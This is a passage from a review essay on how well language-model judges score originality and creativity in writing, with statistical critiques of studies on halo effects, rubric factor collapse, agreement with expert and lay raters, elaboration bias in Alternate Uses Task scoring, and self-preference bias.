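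On a test set of 320 summaries, agreement with expert ratings (α) was between 0.48 and 0.64 for coherence, consistency and relevance, but for fluency it was −0.42 for Gemma and −0.11 for Qwen. This may be partly because the fluency rubric required text without formatting problems, and all the summaries are in lower case. The crowdworkers' fluency ratings disagreed with the experts' almost as much as Gemma's did, with an α of −0.39. A low correlation between fluency and coherence scores here could be mistaken for evidence that a judge separates the two qualities, when the fluency scores are wrong.

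Haldar and colleagues then examined the judges' internal activity just before they gave a score. They used sparse autoencoders, which break this activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each criterion, they picked the features that were active more often on summaries experts had rated high than on those they had rated low, or the reverse. This gave between 42 and 87 features per criterion. The sets differed but overlapped a good deal. Gemma's four sets had 282 entries in total, but only 140 different features.

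A simple statistical model trained on the fluency features predicted the experts' fluency ratings with an α of 0.56 for Gemma and 0.60 for Qwen. So the judges' internal activity contained information about fluency that their scores did not reflect. The comparison somewhat favours the statistical model, because it learned from 1,280 expert ratings. It could also have learned to recognise particular articles or summarisation systems, because the same ones appeared in the training and test data. Haldar and colleagues did not test originality, so we don't know whether a judge with inaccurate originality scores has better information about originality in its internal activity.

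### Factor collapse in general-purpose rubrics

Scores on separate criteria can also be very strongly correlated. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-Turbo, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B as judges on Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of 500 difficult user questions. In a single reply, each judge compared a model's answer with a baseline answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. The prompt instructed the judges not to mix criteria and gave the example that completeness is irrelevant when judging correctness. Scores on most pairs of criteria still had a Spearman correlation above 0.93, averaged over the four judges.

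None of the study's five criteria was originality. The closest was style, which included creativity, varied vocabulary and sentences, a friendly tone and no formulaic constructions. The study therefore shows that judges can merge criteria despite instructions, but it doesn't test whether they merge originality with quality.

Feuer and colleagues also don't state whether they computed the correlations across single answers or each model's average scores. The models ranged from GPT-4 to OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022. If the correlations were computed across averages, such large differences between models would make them high even if the judge separated the criteria well.

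They also tested how well the scores on the five criteria accounted for each judge's overall verdicts, and the result depended heavily on averaging. For single comparisons, the criteria accounted for 74% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, but no more than 13% in those of DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning. After the benchmark's rating formula combined the verdicts into one rating per model, the criteria accounted for practically all of the variation.

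*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study with an almost identical rubric, compared models' overall scores on Arena-Hard-Auto with their scores on each criterion. It used four judges, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. The average Pearson correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.963 for completeness, 0.881 for correctness, 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for conciseness. Every judge's style scores ranked the models in the same order as its overall scores.

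They also ran a factor analysis on 12,000 single judgments by GPT-4o. Factor analysis looks for a few underlying scores, or factors, that could explain the correlations between the observed ones. Here it produced three, which the researchers named quality, accuracy and brevity. The table gives the loadings, which show how strongly each criterion is related to each factor:

| Criterion | Quality | Accuracy | Brevity |
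|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| Completeness | 0.84 | 0.36 | −0.31 |
| Style | 0.81 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| Conciseness | −0.10 | −0.02 | 0.60 |
| Safety | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.02 |

Multiplying two criteria's loadings on each factor and adding the products gives their implied correlation. For completeness and style, this is 0.84 × 0.81 + 0.36 × 0.33 + 0.31 × 0.33 = 0.90. Correctness has an implied correlation of 0.85 with completeness and 0.81 with style. The three criteria were therefore strongly correlated even on single answers, so averaging can't fully explain factor collapse.

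Conciseness had an implied correlation of −0.29 with style, and safety was nearly unrelated to the other criteria. The same judge, using one prompt, therefore scored some criteria alike and others separately. A judge can assess conciseness largely by length. Originality has no such obvious sign in the text, so its scores may be more likely to reflect a general impression of the response, but neither study tested that.

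Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues also damaged one model's answers in various ways and measured how much of its overall score it lost, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. A sarcastic tone lowered the score by 96%, and compressing the answers lowered it by 63%. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered it by only 13%, and making the vocabulary as repetitive as possible lowered it by 8%. This last drop was small even though the style criterion explicitly covered varied vocabulary and creativity, perhaps because the rewriting was often mild. In the printed example, "What a fantastic idea!" became "What a great idea!", and much of the rest was close to the original.

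Both studies used judges from 2025 or earlier, so the correlations they found may not apply to current models. Neither study had human ratings on the same five criteria, so it is unclear how much people would have distinguished between them.

### Essay judges and trained raters

Sunkavalli's essay study compares language-model judges with human raters, and its judges include models as recent as Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sunkavalli preregistered the study, fixing the hypotheses and analysis rules before collecting any scores. One hypothesis was that the judges would show more residual halo than trained human raters, by more than 0.10.

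The evidence for this is weaker than it first seemed. The judges' average residual halo was 0.264 on the Brazilian essays, while the human raters' average was 0.148 on English essays scored with a different rubric. The difference passed the threshold by 0.016. The human average also combined two very different groups. Raters of one set of essays had almost no residual halo (0.00 to 0.07), while raters of the other had 0.26.

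Sunkavalli then had eleven of the judges score the English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and analysed judges and people together:

| Essays | Judges: range | Judges: median | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge exceeded the more halo-prone human rater, and only two judges, both on set 8, exceeded the other one.

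This is better evidence than the original comparison, but it wasn't preregistered. Sunkavalli ran the check after seeing the first result, in response to an independent review, and admits that a negative first result might not have prompted one. The scoring prompts also capped replies at 100 tokens, which left no room for judges to reason before scoring. The traits did not include originality, which raters may find harder to separate from quality than grammar or organisation.

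Even so, the result weakens the case that merged scores are a defect unique to models. *CLIN* (2026) provides a human baseline that includes originality. It reports the correlations among people's ratings of short Persian literary texts for originality, fluency and four other qualities.

Residual halo also varied widely between judges. On the Brazilian essays, it ranged from 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Llama 3.3 70B, the judge in the short-story study, was among the four highest at 0.38, while Meta's newer Llama 4 Maverick had 0.16. Results from one judge may therefore not apply to another, even one from the same company.

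### One call or several

When a judge gives all its scores in one reply, each score can depend on the other criteria in the prompt. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this rubric interference and defines an ideal judge as one that satisfies

M(c, R)[r] = M(c, R′)[r]

An ideal judge would give a text the same score on a criterion regardless of which other criteria the prompt lists. For example, a story's originality score would be the same whether the prompt asks for originality alone or for originality together with fluency and nine other criteria.

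Some researchers prompt judges on one criterion at a time to avoid halo effects. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does this in its main runs and, for comparison, has judges assess the whole rubric at once in further runs.

Sunkavalli tested this precaution by having six of the cheaper judges score 125 of the Brazilian essays again, with a separate call for each of the five competencies. Median residual halo fell by about half, from 0.31 to 0.16, with decreases for five of the six judges. This test was exploratory too, but it compared the same judges on the same essays, so differences between essays or rubrics can't explain the drop.

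Feuer and colleagues also had judges score correctness, conciseness and style one at a time. The models' scores changed dramatically, but their ranking stayed largely the same. The researchers conclude that the failures they found are not a by-product of scoring everything at once. The evidence for that is weaker than it seems, because models as unequal as GPT-4 and OPT-125M would keep their order under many changes of method. The ranking also doesn't show whether a judge's correctness and style scores for the same answer still correlate when it gives them separately. Sunkavalli's finding is compatible with theirs, since separate calls could reduce the halo on single texts without changing which model ranks first.

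Isolated prompting removes only the influence that passes through a shared prompt or reply. A judge that takes polish as a sign of originality will do so in a fresh context too. The merging judge in the lighthouse example could give the polished but clichéd stairs answer a 4 for originality even if nobody asked it about quality. Isolated prompting also automatically prevents rubric interference, whatever the judge's originality score measures, because the prompt contains no other criteria. Llama 3.3 70B gave the model-written stories all of their 5s for originality in separate calls.

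## How judges' verdicts on stories compare with those of writers and readers

In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) had professional writers and three language models answer the same questions about the same 48 stories. The models agreed with the writers about as often as they would by chance. Those models are long out of date, but researchers still use the stories and questions, as Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues did.

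### Ten experts and fourteen yes-or-no tests

Twelve of the stories came from *The New Yorker*. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote another twelve from one-sentence summaries of the same plots. The models tended to write less than they were asked to, so Chakrabarty and colleagues had them expand each story until it was within 200 words of the original. Differences in length or basic plot therefore can't explain much of the gap between the human stories and the models' stories.

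The researchers asked eight creative-writing experts how they would measure creativity in fiction. They condensed the 126 suggestions into 14 yes-or-no tests under Torrance's four headings, and called the set the Torrance Test of Creative Writing. Fluency has yet another meaning here, because its five tests cover pacing, coherence, the ending and other matters of craft.

Ten new experts (writing teachers, literary agents and writers with graduate degrees in creative writing) then applied the tests. Three of them read each story without knowing who had written it. The *New Yorker* stories passed 84.7% of the tests, compared with 30.0% for Claude's stories, 27.9% for GPT-4's and 8.7% for GPT-3.5's.

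The same three models then took a turn as judges. Chakrabarty and colleagues compared their answers with the experts' majority vote using Cohen's κ, where 0 again means chance-level agreement. Over all 14 tests, κ averaged 0.02 for GPT-3.5, 0.04 for GPT-4 and −0.01 for Claude. These are the results for the three originality tests, with the experts' agreement among themselves (Fleiss' κ, a version for more than two raters) for comparison:

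| Originality test | Among experts | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will an average reader get a unique and original idea from the story? | 0.66 | 0.06 | −0.01 | 0.18 |
| Is the story free of clichés? | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Is its form original? | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

The judges' κ averaged 0.12 on the originality tests, higher than the −0.06 on the five fluency tests. They did best at spotting clichés, perhaps because a stock phrase is visible in the text itself, while recognizing a unique idea requires knowing other stories. But with 48 stories, each κ has a standard error of roughly 0.14. Only GPT-4's 0.31 clearly differs from chance, and one such value among 42 could be luck.

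The prompts may have biased the judges toward answering yes. For the test of sensory detail, the experts just answered the question, but the models first had to list everything in the story that appealed to each of the five senses, and collecting that evidence may have made a yes more likely. Five of GPT-4's 14 values were 0.00, the value a judge gets for giving every story the same answer. Still, a judge that passed every *New Yorker* story and failed the rest would have agreed with the experts on originality far more than any of these three did.

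### When lay readers side with the judges

*Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2024) compared models with ordinary people, a lower standard than *The New Yorker*. The researchers had 60 people in the UK and 60 models write stories of about five sentences based on three cue words, such as *stamp*, *letter* and *send*. The instructions ruled out the obvious plot, in this case stamping a letter and sending it. They removed unusable stories, leaving 431.

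Three groups rated the stories from 1 to 5. The experts, two psychology graduate students with creative-writing experience, rated all 431 stories. Ninety-six lay readers rated 273 of them, with five readers per story. The judges were the language models Claude, Gemini and GPT-4, whose scores the researchers averaged.

| | Experts: human stories | Experts: model stories | Lay readers: human stories | Lay readers: model stories | Judges: human stories | Judges: model stories |
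|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.58 | 2.33 | 2.45 | 3.65 | 2.41 | 4.26 |
| Originality | 3.96 | 2.70 | 2.48 | 3.47 | 2.33 | 4.22 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 1.68 | 2.21 | 2.96 | 2.01 | 3.74 |
| Effectiveness | 3.87 | 2.17 | 2.70 | 3.33 | 2.86 | 4.14 |

The experts rated the human stories 1.26 points more original than the model stories. Lay readers rated the model stories more original by 0.99 points, and the language-model judges rated them more original by 1.89. The judges would probably pass a check against lay readers alone, but they would fail one against the experts.

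The study also has a human baseline for factor collapse. The judges' scores on the four criteria correlated with one another at 0.92 to 0.99, the experts' at 0.83 to 0.89, and the lay readers' at 0.64 to 0.74. The judges therefore seem to have separated the criteria least. But part of each correlation may come from pooling two groups of stories with very different averages. Based on the averages and standard deviations, this gap alone would make originality and effectiveness scores correlate at about 0.60 for the judges and 0.49 for the experts, even if the two criteria were unrelated within each group. Lay readers' ratings were also noisier, which lowers correlations, so these readers may not have separated the criteria as well as their figures suggest.

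Ismayilzada and colleagues then looked for properties of the stories that predicted creativity ratings. One was semantic diversity, the average distance in meaning between a story and the others written from the same cue words, which is close to originality as rarity. More unusual stories got higher ratings from experts (standardised coefficient 0.56) but lower ones from lay readers (−0.32) and judges (−0.58). Lay readers and judges also favoured stories that used a greater number of different words, while the experts did not. These coefficients may partly reflect the preference for model stories, because the models wrote longer stories that were more alike.

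The experts may have marked stories down for seeming artificial, since they correctly guessed whether a person or a model had written a story 94% of the time. But recognizing a model's writing doesn't necessarily make readers like it less. Lay readers guessed correctly 81% of the time and still preferred the model stories.

The experts also rated far more of the stories, 431 each, compared with an average of about 14 for each lay reader. The phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in the model stories, while no five-word phrase appeared more than twice in the human ones. The experts could easily have noticed this repetition, but someone reading 14 stories might not, and a judge that scores one story at a time can't. So the experts may have rated originality better here because they knew what was common in this set, regardless of their training.

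Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, found a similar division among 101 raters of five sets of stories and film synopses. They measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and changes in sentiment. For each rater, they trained a statistical model to predict which of two texts that person had rated higher. The raters fell into two clusters. One, mostly lay readers, gave most weight to readability and rich vocabulary. The other, mostly experts, gave more weight to how themes developed, rhetorical variety and changes in sentiment.

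This could explain why some studies find that models write better than people and others find the opposite. However, each of the five datasets used only one kind of rater, so lay readers and experts rated different texts. Marco and colleagues also added up each person's ratings on all criteria, so their results measure overall preference, not originality. *Can Good Writing Be Generative? (2026)* uses a better design for comparing the groups, in which 28 trained writers and 131 lay readers judge pairs of human and AI excerpts with the same content, but its questions cover writing quality and style rather than originality.

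### Harsh judges and generous judges

In the study by Tutone and colleagues, the judge gave every model-written story a 5 for originality. For *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 150 film plots by people, which they labelled creative, and 150 by language models, which they labelled uncreative. To check these labels, they had 18 annotators compare 100 pairs of plots. The annotators found the human plot more creative in 88 of them.

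The judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, first analysed each plot's strengths and weaknesses, then scored its background, logic, development and originality from 1 to 5. Lu and colleagues counted a plot as creative if it scored at least 4 for both logic and originality. Only 3 of the 150 human plots and none of the model plots met that standard, so the judge's overall accuracy was 51%, about the same as tossing a coin.

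That figure depends heavily on the cut-off. The judge's scores averaged 2.69 for the human plots and 2.02 for the model plots, with standard deviations of 0.76 and 0.55. If the scores were roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen human plot would outscore a randomly chosen model plot about 76% of the time. The judge was fairly good at ranking plots but seldom gave a 4. A lower cut-off would have accepted more of the human plots, but also some of the model plots.

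In a separate test on machine-learning papers submitted to a conference, not stories, Lu and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.159 between the judge's scores for "contribution" and those of human reviewers. That score covers the importance of the questions and the value of the results as well as the originality of the ideas. The judge also saw only each paper's introduction. The highest correlation that any judge reached was 0.234, for GPT-4o on the same score.

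The prompt is probably one reason for the harsh scores on film plots. In earlier trials with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Lu and colleagues asked for a novelty score using written criteria alone. The judges often gave scores in the middle and upper part of the scale and rarely gave a 1 or a 2. The final prompt required a critical analysis before any scores and described every point on the scale. To get a 5 for originality, a plot had to be "exceptionally creative and surprising or inspiring throughout". Tutone and colleagues' prompt was less demanding, requiring only clear evidence of originality for a 5.

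Lu and colleagues' prompt also told the judge that it was "a rigorous reviewer", but that phrase may have mattered less than it seems. When they tested research papers using role-play with constraints but without the detailed rubric, the contribution scores were indistinguishable from those given under plain novelty criteria.

Scores also depend on which model is the judge. In the test on research papers, Lu and colleagues sorted some papers into groups and averaged each judge's contribution scores for the accepted and rejected papers in each group. Although the prompt asked for rigour and mentioned an acceptance rate of no more than 30%, 27 of Claude 3 Haiku's 28 averages were the maximum of 4, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ranged from 1.00 to 3.50.

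The texts being judged probably affect the verdicts as well. Ismayilzada and colleagues' judges rated human stories much lower for originality (2.33) than model stories (4.22) in the same experiment, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred the human film plots. Those plots were synopses of professionally made films, while the human stories in Ismayilzada and colleagues' study were five sentences long and written by amateurs. This would fit a judge that favors polished writing, but the two studies also used different judges, prompts and kinds of text, and neither varied these one at a time.

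Lu and colleagues ran one small test that varied the wording but kept the idea the same. The judge scored three versions of the same film plots, one each from Wikipedia and two film-summary sites, and its average scores were 2.85, 2.85 and 2.65. They count this as an inconsistency, but a difference of 0.20 is small next to standard deviations of about 0.8. The small difference suggests that the judge responded mostly to the plots and only a little to the wording, although averages could hide larger changes for single films.

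Small changes to the wording of a question can change many of a judge's verdicts. When Lu and colleagues asked whether the solution to a practical problem was "unconventional" instead of "conventional", about 20% of the judge's verdicts contradicted its earlier ones. *Is the Judge Its Twin? (2026)*, a study of very short fiction, tested judges' competence before using their verdicts. In a pilot, asking which of two stories was "better" worked, but asking which was more "creative" did not. Judges may therefore be able to rank stories by quality but not by creativity.

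### Pairs of texts without obvious errors

All of these studies mixed human-written and model-written texts, so a judge's rating of originality is hard to separate from any preference for human or model writing. Ying, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, avoided this problem by using only model-written texts. Their benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,800 pairs of responses to the same prompt, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. They removed texts with serious grammatical errors, factual errors or clear departures from the prompt, and rejected pairs that differed greatly in length. This filtering was meant to make judges choose only on creativity, style and emotional effect.

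Fourteen judges picked the better text in 53.9% of pairs on average. With so many pairs, that is statistically distinguishable from chance, although Ying and colleagues say it isn't. A judge that guessed on 1,200 pairs would score between about 47.2% and 52.8% in 95% of cases, given a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. In English, nine of the 14 judges scored above that range, four scored within it and one scored below it. The best, Doubao-1.5-Pro from ByteDance, reached 68.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 65.7%.

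The results are only weak evidence about originality in particular, because annotators gave each text a single score from 0 to 3, where 3 meant creative, stylish, engaging and fit to publish, and 2 meant competent but predictable. The judges also had to weigh creativity, style and emotional resonance together in one verdict. If a judge preferred the more original text and the annotators preferred the more elegant one, the judge's answer counted as wrong.

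Many of the texts aren't stories. The 51 categories include meeting minutes, product manuals and cover letters. The judges averaged 53.2% on English fiction alone, so leaving out the other genres doesn't help them. Ying and colleagues emphasize the large differences between genres, such as OpenAI's o3 scoring 72.0% on English poetry and 21.7% on scripts. These percentages are consistent with samples of only 25 poetry pairs and 23 script pairs, so chance could explain much of the difference in one judge's scores. But 13 of the 14 judges scored below 50% on English scripts, which suggests that they shared a preference the annotators did not.

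The texts in each pair also seem only loosely matched in length. The standard deviation of length was 1,802 for the preferred English texts and 593 for the rejected ones. If paired texts were nearly equal in length, these figures would be nearly equal too.

Ying and colleagues also tested seven reward models. They report in their summary that the models that write out their reasoning before scoring achieve 81.8%, but this is the English result of the best of the three. The other two reached 56.8% and 62.5%, so the average is 67.0%. In the same table, the English results of two other reward models, AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, match in nine of ten figures and differ only slightly in the tenth (48.0 and 49.0). Two unrelated models are very unlikely to match this closely by chance, so one row is probably a copying error. It doesn't affect the figures for the 14 judges.

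Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested newer judges on 263 of the same pairs, showing each pair in both orders. Their benchmark, LongJudgeBench, also covers research reports and other long documents. These are the results for creative writing without a rubric:

| Judge | Accuracy | Pairs in which the verdict changed with the order |
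|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 63.9% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 61.6% | 16.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.8% | 43.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 62.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 10.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 46.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 78.7% |

The judges averaged 57.7%, compared with the original 53.9%. This is weak evidence of progress because the judges are different and the sample is smaller. The largest and newest judges were not the best. Adding a rubric raised the average only to 57.8%.

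Similar accuracies can have different causes. A judge whose verdict changes with the order of the stories is right once and wrong once, so it scores 50% on that pair. Without those pairs, accuracy is about 72% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which gave the same verdict in both orders on roughly 100 pairs, but only about 57% for Kimi-K2.6. DeepSeek often seems to have had no firm preference, but its consistent verdicts usually matched the annotators'. Kimi had firm preferences that often differed from theirs. Asking in both orders and discarding contradictory verdicts would therefore improve DeepSeek's accuracy a good deal but Kimi's very little.

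Judges do better on stories that are less carefully matched. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses 2,480 pairs of Reddit stories, labelled by readers' votes. The best judge without special training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the readers 73% of the time, and reward models trained on such votes reached 78%. Perhaps Reddit stories differ more in basic competence, which judges can recognise, than the texts that passed Ying and colleagues' filters. Votes depend on when a story appears and how many people see it, so they measure popularity as well as quality, and they don't isolate originality.

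### How much agreement is possible

Experts disagree with one another, so no judge can agree perfectly with all of them. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding (2026)*, a survey, makes this point about the near-zero results of the Torrance Test of Creative Writing. Agreement among the experts on single tests averaged only 0.41 and ranged from 0.27 to 0.66.

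Disagreement among the experts doesn't account for the judges' low scores. Chakrabarty and colleagues compared the judges with the majority vote of three experts, which is more reliable than one expert's answer. Given an agreement of 0.41 between individual experts, the Spearman–Brown formula puts the reliability of three experts at about 0.68. The square root of that, 0.82, is roughly the highest score a judge could reach. The formula is meant for averages, not majority votes, so the limit is only approximate, but it is far above the 0.04 that GPT-4 reached. The clearest case is the question about a unique and original idea, where the experts agreed unusually well (0.66) and GPT-4 still scored −0.01.

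The experts' agreement may also be higher than it would be on a more uniform set of stories. They agreed more strongly on how many tests a story passed, with a correlation of 0.69. But a quarter of the stories came from *The New Yorker* and passed most of the tests, while the rest failed most of them. Experts who noticed that difference would have agreed fairly well even if they disagreed about every story within each group. On model stories alone, their agreement and the highest score a judge could reach would probably both be lower.

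People sometimes take the agreement between two experts as the most that a judge can achieve, but a good judge can exceed it. In *The Alien Space of Science (2026)*, experts and a judge compared ten pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 58% of the time, while the judge agreed with a single expert 68% of the time. Suppose that each pair has a better report and that every expert, deciding independently, picks it with probability *p*. Two experts then agree with probability

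p² + (1 − p)²

which is 0.58 when *p* is 0.70. A perfect judge would therefore match a single expert only 70% of the time, so 68% would be nearly as high as possible. The judge also matched the majority of five experts on 8 of the 10 pairs. With so few pairs the estimate is imprecise (the 95% interval for the 68% runs from 54% to 80%), and research reports aren't stories.

The same reasoning applies to WritingPreferenceBench. Ying and colleagues accepted a pair if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text, so up to a third of the individual verdicts could contradict the final labels. An accuracy of 65% might be close to what a single annotator would achieve, or well below it, depending on how many pairs all three annotators agreed on.

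All of these calculations treat disagreement as error around a correct answer. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues object that differences between creativity raters can be systematic and meaningful, and that a majority vote erases them. This is especially plausible for originality, because a reader who has seen a plot twist many times and one who has never seen it may both be accurate about how new it is to them. If an expert panel and a lay panel disagree for that reason, their average score describes neither group, and a judge that matches it may not agree with any actual reader.

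*Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?* (Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues, 2025) ranked 90 poems by where they had been published, so its yardstick didn't depend on new ratings. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o could match this ranking better than non-experts did, especially when they assessed the poems in small batches. Model judges therefore don't always do worse than people on whole pieces of creative writing. But editors choose poems for their craft, subject and fit with a magazine as well as their originality, and the models may have seen some of the published poems in training.

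## How length, polish and familiar style raise originality scores

It is hard to tell from whole stories what raises a judge's originality scores, because plot, length and wording all differ. The Alternate Uses Task, a creativity test that asks for unusual uses of a common object such as a brick, gives researchers more control. Most answers are a sentence or two at most, so a researcher can shorten or reword one and keep the idea. In such experiments, added detail can raise automatic originality scores considerably. There is weaker evidence that judges favour ideas just because they generated them.

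### Uses for a shoe and a fork

*The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026) compared human and automatic ratings of 4,813 answers in Italian. Eighty-one psychology students had three minutes to name uses for a shoe and another three for a fork. They answered aloud, and an experimenter transcribed the recordings. GPT-4o got the same instructions in 81 separate chats. It averaged 43.8 ideas per chat, compared with 15.6 per student, and wrote 3,548 of the answers.

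Two people intensively trained in the task scored the originality of every answer from 1 to 5, without knowing who had written it. Three language models also scored the answers. GPT-4o was a model judge in the usual sense, prompted with the human raters' instructions. Researchers had trained the other two, OCSAI and CLAUS, specifically to predict people's ratings in this task, OCSAI on 27,217 rated answers and CLAUS on 136,621.

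Domanti and colleagues then reduced each answer to its core idea and had the automatic raters score it again. They took the method from Vikram Arora and colleagues (2025), who had used "Portable Zen Garden" as the short form of an answer about filling a shoe with sand and pebbles and making a rake from toothpicks. The human raters scored only the full answers.

The researchers also split the students into a more creative and a less creative half, according to their average originality scores. The averages were as follows:

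| Rater | Text | GPT-4o's answers | More creative students | Less creative students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Full | 1.99 | 2.11 | 1.96 |
| GPT-4o | Full | 3.49 | 3.07 | 2.37 |
| GPT-4o | Core idea | 2.06 | 2.78 | 2.04 |
| OCSAI | Full | 2.87 | 2.70 | 2.62 |
| OCSAI | Core idea | 2.77 | 2.80 | 2.46 |
| CLAUS | Full | 3.31 | 3.09 | 2.96 |
| CLAUS | Core idea | 3.02 | 3.10 | 2.95 |

All three automatic raters (GPT-4o, CLAUS and OCSAI) scored GPT-4o's full answers above those of the more creative half of the students, while people placed them between the more and less creative halves. When the answers were shortened to their core ideas, all three raters put the more creative students first, though OCSAI's margin narrowly missed statistical significance. GPT-4o's average score for its own answers fell by 1.43 points, while its average for the more creative students fell by only 0.29.

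Longer and more detailed answers seem to get higher originality scores than their ideas justify. Domanti and colleagues call the preference for GPT-4o's full answers a self-preference bias, but OCSAI and CLAUS showed the same preference without having written any of the answers, so *elaboration bias* is a better name.

Without human ratings of the core ideas, nobody can be sure that the automatic raters were wrong to reward detail, because the detail is sometimes part of the idea itself. Suppose someone suggests using a shoe as "a musical instrument: stretch rubber bands across the opening of the shoe and pluck them". Shortening this to "a musical instrument" would make it vague and rather ordinary, so a lower score would be fair.

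The human ratings are also coarse. About 94% of them were exactly 2, so the two raters hardly distinguished one ordinary idea from another. They rated the more creative students 0.12 points higher than GPT-4o, which is roughly half a standard deviation because the ratings vary so little. The difference is clearer among the highest scores: 13 of the students' 1,265 answers scored 4 or more, compared with only 6 of GPT-4o's 3,548.

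The two raters had also read the whole set, 74% of which was written by GPT-4o, and they scored partly on how rare each idea was. Like the experts who rated all 431 five-sentence stories, they may have marked down ideas that kept recurring. This could explain part of the disagreement over the full answers, but not why shortening those answers lowered their scores so much.

OCSAI also seemed less reliable when human and machine answers were mixed. Its scores correlated with people's scores at 0.59 for the students' answers, but at only 0.28 once GPT-4o's answers were included. Checking OCSAI on human answers alone would therefore have overstated its reliability for the mixed set in this study.

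### Whether the machine advantage survives a length control

Min Tang and colleagues (2025) had encountered elaboration bias earlier. Dolan (2025) describes their experiment in *Humans still beat AI at one key creative task, new study finds*. In it, 202 students in Germany worked on creative tasks with another student, Google or ChatGPT. Human judges rated the student pairs' ideas the most original, but OCSAI gave higher scores to the ideas produced with ChatGPT, which tended to be longer. According to Dolan, ChatGPT's advantage disappeared when Tang and colleagues controlled for length. Domanti and colleagues describe it as significantly reduced, which suggests that some of it remained.

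Arora and colleagues also controlled for elaboration, and their result seems to contradict this. They gave OCSAI only the core ideas from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0, and it still rated them more original than the students' ideas.

The two studies differ in ways that could matter. Tang's students wrote their answers with ChatGPT, whereas Arora's machine answers came straight from the models. Their controls also differ. A statistical control for character count estimates what the scores would be at equal length, but it can remove real originality if better ideas take longer to explain. Cutting an answer to its label removes the explanation and any part of the idea it contained.

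The conflict looks smaller when Domanti and colleagues' students are treated as one group, as Arora's were. With both halves weighted equally, OCSAI's average score is about 2.63 for the students' core ideas and 2.77 for GPT-4o's. Shortening the answers therefore reduced GPT-4o's lead over the average student from 0.21 to 0.14 points. Under CLAUS, the lead fell from 0.29 points to zero. Only GPT-4o's ratings reversed the order, putting its own answers 0.77 points ahead of the average student's before shortening and 0.35 behind afterward. Detail thus accounts for about a third of the machine advantage under OCSAI and all of it under CLAUS, so it isn't surprising that studies disagree.

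The average student is also a fairer comparison for GPT-4o than the top half of students. Domanti and colleagues repeated the split for each automatic rater using that rater's own scores, so some students got into the top half partly by luck, which inflates its average. They did not select GPT-4o's best chats in the same way.

### The same ideas in plainer words

In *AI is Misled by GenAI*, Urban, Kmoníčková and Urban (2025) collected answers to a modified Alternate Uses Task from seven language models and 30 people, then reworded the models' answers to make them less wordy while keeping the core ideas. OCSAI, CLAUS and two tools that measure *semantic distance* scored the results. Semantic distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the object and the answer, which are represented as directions in a space of word meanings. Domanti and colleagues give the example of using a shovel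 to throw tennis balls for a dog. The object and the answer are 68 degrees apart, so the distance is 0.63.

The models' answers, in their original wording, scored higher for originality than people's by a median of *d* = 1.46, where *d* is the difference between two averages in standard deviations. After the rewording, the advantage fell to 0.80. If the scores are bell-shaped, a randomly chosen model score would beat a randomly chosen human score about 85% of the time before the rewording and 71% after. So wording accounts for a little under half of the advantage.

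The rest may be a real difference in originality, or it may be style that the rewording failed to remove, and four automatic scores aren't enough to tell which. The experiment also can't separate polish from length, because less wordy answers are usually shorter. Lu and colleagues' small test with film plots suggests that wording alone may matter less, since summaries from three different websites got nearly the same average scores.

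Urban and colleagues also found that the models' answers varied less than people's, both before the rewording (*d* = 0.85) and after it (0.57). An idea can be very different from what most people would write even if every model writes it. Whether it counts as original depends on the comparison group, and none of these scores compares an answer with those of other models.

### Why a judge might favour text it finds probable

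A judge may also score its own text, or text in a similar style, higher than human raters do, a tendency called *self-preference*. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng linked this tendency to judges' ability to recognise their own writing. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri proposed the simpler explanation that judges favour text to which they assign high probability, whoever wrote it.

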